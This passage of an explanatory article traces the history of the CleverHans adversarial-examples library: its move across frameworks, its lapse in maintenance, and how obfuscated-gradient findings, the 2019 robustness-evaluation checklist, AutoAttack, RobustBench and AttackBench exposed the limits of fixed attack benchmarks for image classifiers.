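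The method assumes that an attacker can try many attacks and see which one works. Goodfellow discussed several cases where this might not be true. A service might ban an account that seems to be testing attacks, although an attacker with a copy of the model could test them privately. An attacker who sees the input only at the last moment may not have time to try many attacks.

Bundling attacks can overstate the error rate of a model that behaves randomly. Suppose a model gets any image wrong 10% of the time by chance, whatever the attacker does. Ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one mistake, so a bundle that counts any single mistake as a success would report an error rate of about 65%. But if the attacker submits the successful image again, the model still gets it wrong only 10% of the time. Goodfellow suggested running each candidate several times and choosing the one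 with the best average result.

He urged researchers to switch to bundling whenever they used attacks to evaluate a defence. But the template sentence in the project's README for v4.0.0 still reports one accuracy figure from one attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method.

### From TensorFlow 1 to three frameworks

The first release ran on TensorFlow, and its tutorial used Keras to build the model. Keras could run on either TensorFlow or an older framework, Theano, and the developers told users in the v1.0.0 README to choose TensorFlow. The library also had some Theano support of its own. In v2.0.0, the developers deprecated that support (marked it for removal) and made Keras optional.

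Version 3.0.0 added only partial PyTorch support. No new release followed v3.0.1 for more than two years, although development continued. In August 2019, Antillon (2019) asked on the developers' Google Groups mailing list for an experimental public release of the code for JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, partly so that people could write tutorials without a special setup. The answer was to follow the README's instructions for installing the latest development code. This was practical for tutorials, but researchers who wanted to use the new code for benchmarks had to break the rule about using a numbered release.

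The developers included trial versions of the new code in v3.1.0, released in February 2021, which they announced as the last release for TensorFlow 1 and Python 2. Some projects kept using the older versions. For example, Muldal limited a DeepMind research project to CleverHans 3.0.1 through 3.1.0 and TensorFlow versions below 2, because later CleverHans releases would not work with TensorFlow 1.

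Version 4.0.0, released that July, supported JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are available in all three, and the README in Ecosyste.ms lists tutorials that use them. The other attacks available vary by framework. The maintainers wrote that they were prioritising PyTorch and welcomed contributions for the others. They also set up separate folders for defences in each framework. They kept the old TensorFlow 1 code in a folder named after v3.1.0, so researchers can still run attacks that nobody has rewritten.

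Supporting three frameworks made the version number less informative. In v2.1.0, an attack's name and the release number identified one piece of code. In v4.0.0, projected gradient descent has a separate implementation for each framework, and a bug could affect one without affecting the others. The README's reporting rules don't mention the framework, but a researcher should now report it. The release note for v4.0.0 doesn't cover whether scores from 3.x and 4.x are comparable, so the new major version number is the only warning that they might not be.

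### The state of the project in 2025 and 2026

The latest release on PyPI, v4.0.0, is more than five years old. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository's last change to 10 April 2024 and counted no commits in the year to May 2025. In January 2025, Snyk, a company that scans software for security problems, rated the project's maintenance "Inactive" on its *cleverhans* page. In August 2025, an automated check by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, gave the project 0 out of 10 for maintenance because it found no commits or activity on reported issues in the previous 90 days.

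People still download the library, though not in large numbers. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,707 monthly downloads from PyPI in September 2025. In 2026, DepScope's *cleverhans* listed 209 a week, or roughly 900 a month. The two services may count differently, so the figures are only weak evidence of a decline.

The project looks much more active when judged by its stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users give to code they like. But users rarely remove a star, so the total is a better measure of how well known the library became than of how many people use it now. CleverHans had 6,229 stars in January 2025 and 6,354 that September, and the CleverHans Lab page on GitHub showed about 6,300 in March 2026.

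The README still describes CleverHans as "under continual development", as it did in November 2016, but that description is now out of date. The same file lists the software that the maintainers test against, including Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, all from 2020 or earlier. The examples folder has been empty since they dropped support for TensorFlow 1.

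## How far did CleverHans standardise robustness evaluation, and why did other tools overtake it?

CleverHans helped to standardise which attacks researchers ran, but it could not standardise what counted as a good result. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described testing new defences against iterative attacks as standard practice. Their examples were the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all of which CleverHans included. Other libraries offered the same attacks, so not everyone used the CleverHans versions.

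Some researchers did use its code. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built on CleverHans to test a defence that uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. Before classifying an input, Defense-GAN replaces it with the closest image it can get the generator to produce, which should remove the attacker's changes. It correctly classified 98.8% of MNIST digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method.

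### The 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a contest in adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The starter code was in the CleverHans repository, and two CleverHans authors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, were among the organisers. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), has three co-authors from top-placing teams who are also listed as authors of CleverHans v2.1.0.

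One of the three was Yinpeng Dong, whose team won both attack tracks with the momentum iterative method, which CleverHans later added. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the organisers supplied 5,000 images and set the maximum change at 4 to 16 brightness levels. Each attack produced one altered version of each image, which the organisers ran through every defence. The team's winning untargeted entry took ten steps against eight models at once, to find changes that would also fool models not used in the attack.

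The winning defence beat 106 other teams' entries. Its developers trained networks to clean up images from 14 kinds of attack, then averaged the outputs of four classifiers, as described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The defence faced 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, far more than CleverHans offered. But each altered image had to work against every defence, so attackers could not tailor images to the denoiser. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser directly and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

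*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) describes plans for a follow-up contest that would reuse some of the 2017 code. The new contest's attack template worked with any framework, while CleverHans still required TensorFlow.

### Why a fixed set of attacks cannot certify a model

In June 2018, Papernot and colleagues still claimed in the v2.1.0 report that high accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark "corresponds to a robust model". In a lecture summary published the same month, Goodfellow made the weaker claim that users of the library could be sure their model was robust "to the best known attacks". Even that was too strong, because v2.1.0 didn't include the more effective methods that Athalye and colleagues had published in February.

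The three-feature classifier from earlier shows how a standard attack can miss an adversarial example that is easy to reach. Its input was (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), and the fast gradient sign method fooled it by changing the input to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). If a defence rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change to any feature disappears, so the gradient is zero. The attack then leaves the input unchanged, and the model appears robust. But (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) still fools it, because rounding doesn't change those numbers.

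An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by running the model as usual but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. This restores the original gradient, and the attack works again. Athalye and colleagues called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It is hard to package in a library because the attacker has to study the defence and choose a smooth substitute for the part that blocks the gradient.

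They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, another major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Some of the defences hid the gradient with a step like rounding. Others made the model behave randomly, so that a gradient calculated on one run was a poor guide to the next, or put the image through such a long calculation that the gradient became useless. These are some of the results, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 for the adaptive attacks:

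| Defence | What interferes with the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixels become strings of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Same | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Each run alters the image differently | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long calculation cleans the image first | 46% | 9% |

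The thermometer result is especially awkward for CleverHans because Goodfellow and another of the library's authors, Aurko Roy, helped to invent that defence. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its inventors knew that ordinary gradient attacks wouldn't work on such strings, so they designed a special one, but it was too weak. Their own results suggested this, because adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model only reduced it to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

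Athalye and colleagues only partially defeated Defense-GAN. Samangouei and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that the defence's repeated search for a matching image would make gradient attacks difficult. Athalye's team found adversarial examples among the images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version is accidentally protected by its imperfect search, and the best attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 98.8% result, because this test limited L2 distance and the 98.8% came from an L∞ attack.

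Standard attacks sometimes gave reliable results. Madry's team had tested adversarial training thoroughly with iterative attacks, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness the team had claimed. But a high score from a fixed set of attacks looks the same whether the model is robust or its gradients are useless.

### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, several of CleverHans's authors published advice that contradicted the library's original promise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) states that running existing attacks with default settings "is not sufficient, even if these attacks are state-of-the-art". Its co-authors Carlini, Papernot, Goodfellow, Kurakin and Rauber had worked on CleverHans, and Rauber and Wieland Brendel had worked on Foolbox.

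They argued that existing attacks had a good chance of working badly on a new defence, because people had developed and tuned them against existing ones. They wanted researchers to start with library attacks, ask why a defence might make them fail, and modify them accordingly. They considered tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

Some of the advice applies directly to how people used CleverHans:

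- Researchers should never rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, although the library's sample benchmark sentence does exactly that.
- Running both the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent adds little, because they are nearly the same attack.
- On common image datasets with a budget of 8/255, an attack with full access to the model may need hundreds of steps. CleverHans v2.1.0 used 10 or 40 by default. A researcher can check by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often.

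The checklist also includes tests that can expose a broken attack. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on those images, so accuracy above chance at that budget means the attack has failed. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should eventually fool the model on every image.

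Shared attack code was still useful. Carlini and colleagues noted that existing attacks had defeated "an unfortunately large number of defenses" without modification. A library can therefore help researchers catch a weak defence before publishing it, even though passing its tests doesn't show that a defence is strong. The checklist recommended CleverHans and Foolbox as aids to reproducible research.

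It also mentioned that Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Only four of the nine had complete source code available. So people trying to check a published claim mainly lacked working code for the defences, which CleverHans had never tried to collect.

### What the rival tools added

The later tools are either libraries that let the user choose an attack, as CleverHans does, or tools that make the choice for the user.

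| Tool | Year of paper | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 2017 | Support for several frameworks, with a focus on finding the smallest change that fools a model |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 2018 | IBM's broader collection, with many defences as well as attacks |
| AdverTorch | 2019 | Attacks, defences and adversarial training written for PyTorch |
| Torchattacks | 2020 | A simple collection of attacks for PyTorch |
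| AutoAttack | 2020 | A fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning |
| RobustBench | 2021 | A public ranking of defended models, with downloadable copies |

AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, came closest to the standard test CleverHans's founders had wanted. Its four attacks include APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and one attack that doesn't use gradients. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail, which is attack bundling with the attacks chosen in advance. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case.

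AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, so a new defence could defeat it without being robust. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack for its rankings, reduces this risk by limiting which defences can enter. It excludes models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each input. These criteria are close to the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye's team had found. RobustBench can also use the result of an adaptive attack if that gives a lower accuracy. These rules make the ranking more trustworthy, but it can't assess every kind of defence.

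Framework support is the clearest difference between CleverHans and the tools that overtook it. CleverHans had only partial PyTorch support until v4.0.0 in July 2021, by which time AdverTorch and Torchattacks were available. Foolbox had also been rewritten in 2020 to run directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Maintenance seems to have mattered too, because AdverTorch, the new Foolbox, Torchattacks and AutoAttack all appeared during the two years when CleverHans had no new release. Both are plausible reasons why users switched, but they are inferred from the tools' features and release dates.

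The evidence on speed is mixed. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) timed different implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the fastest of their models, CleverHans took 23 seconds and the library AdvLib took 3, although AdvLib used somewhat fewer steps. On a much larger model, with almost the same number of steps, CleverHans took 282 seconds and AdvLib 262. The CleverHans version seems to have a roughly fixed overhead of 20 seconds, which would be a noticeable delay in small experiments but matter much less in a large evaluation.

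### Testing the attack code itself

AttackBench compares attacks on a fixed set of models, the reverse of the usual test. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 attack implementations from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from code by the attacks' inventors. They ran them on five models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a smaller selection on four models for ImageNet, a larger image collection.

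Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. A typical attack step uses one forward pass to calculate the model's answer and one backward pass to calculate a gradient, so the limit allowed about 1,000 steps. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks do much more work in each step.

To score an attack, Cinà's team plotted how the model's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. A better attack brings accuracy down sooner and leaves less area under the curve. They then built an ideal curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. The score, called optimality, is

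(A − area for this attack) / (A − area for the ideal curve)

where A is the area if no attack ever worked, up to the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero. If A is 0.9, the attack's area is 0.45 and the ideal area is 0.3, the score is 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%.

The libraries now give almost identical results for the fast gradient sign method. Under L∞, the CleverHans, Foolbox, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust versions all scored 84.1% on one model, 62.1% on another and 51.8% on a third. CleverHans was motivated by the problem of two groups getting different results from the same named attack, and for this simple method that problem has largely disappeared.

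It has not disappeared for more complicated attacks. These are the optimality scores for the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack on the five CIFAR-10 models, in per cent, with averages calculated from them:

| Library | No defence | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | Defence that obscures gradients | Adversarial training with data augmentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
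| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

CleverHans had the best version on two models and the worst on one. On the model with the certified defence, its attack failed on almost a quarter of the images even with no limit on how much it could change them. This is one of the warning signs in the 2019 checklist. Cinà's team had shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit the 2,000-pass limit, so the full version might have done better.

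Cinà and colleagues found that the highest-ranked attacks usually came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the inventors' own code, and that CleverHans, ART and DeepRobust did not consistently rank near the top. CleverHans's selection of attacks may explain its results more than the quality of its code does. Its Carlini–Wagner attack did about as well on average as Foolbox's, but the CIFAR-10 results include only one other CleverHans attack, the fast gradient sign method. Most of the top-ranked attacks were newer.

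A single setting can make a large difference. Under the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART, which by default restarted the attack from five random points, while the original used one. More restarts usually help, but here the number of passes was limited, and the restarts used them up before the attack could look for smaller changes. On ImageNet under L∞, though, the original code scored only 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%, apparently because they used different loss functions.

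AttackBench's authors had a stake in these rankings. Two of them, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, wrote AdvLib, and members of the team also invented several of the top-ranked attacks. The code is public, so others can check the results. The ideal curve also depends on the attacks used to build it. All 102 implementations rely on gradients, so if a defence masked its gradients against all of them, an attack could score close to 100% and still miss most of the model's weaknesses.

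In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues named APGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD as the most consistent attacks. They publish the scores on a leaderboard that they can update without rerunning the older attacks. They pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, so a weak attack could lead someone to certify an unsafe model. They advised anyone evaluating a model to audit the attack code first, whichever library it comes from.
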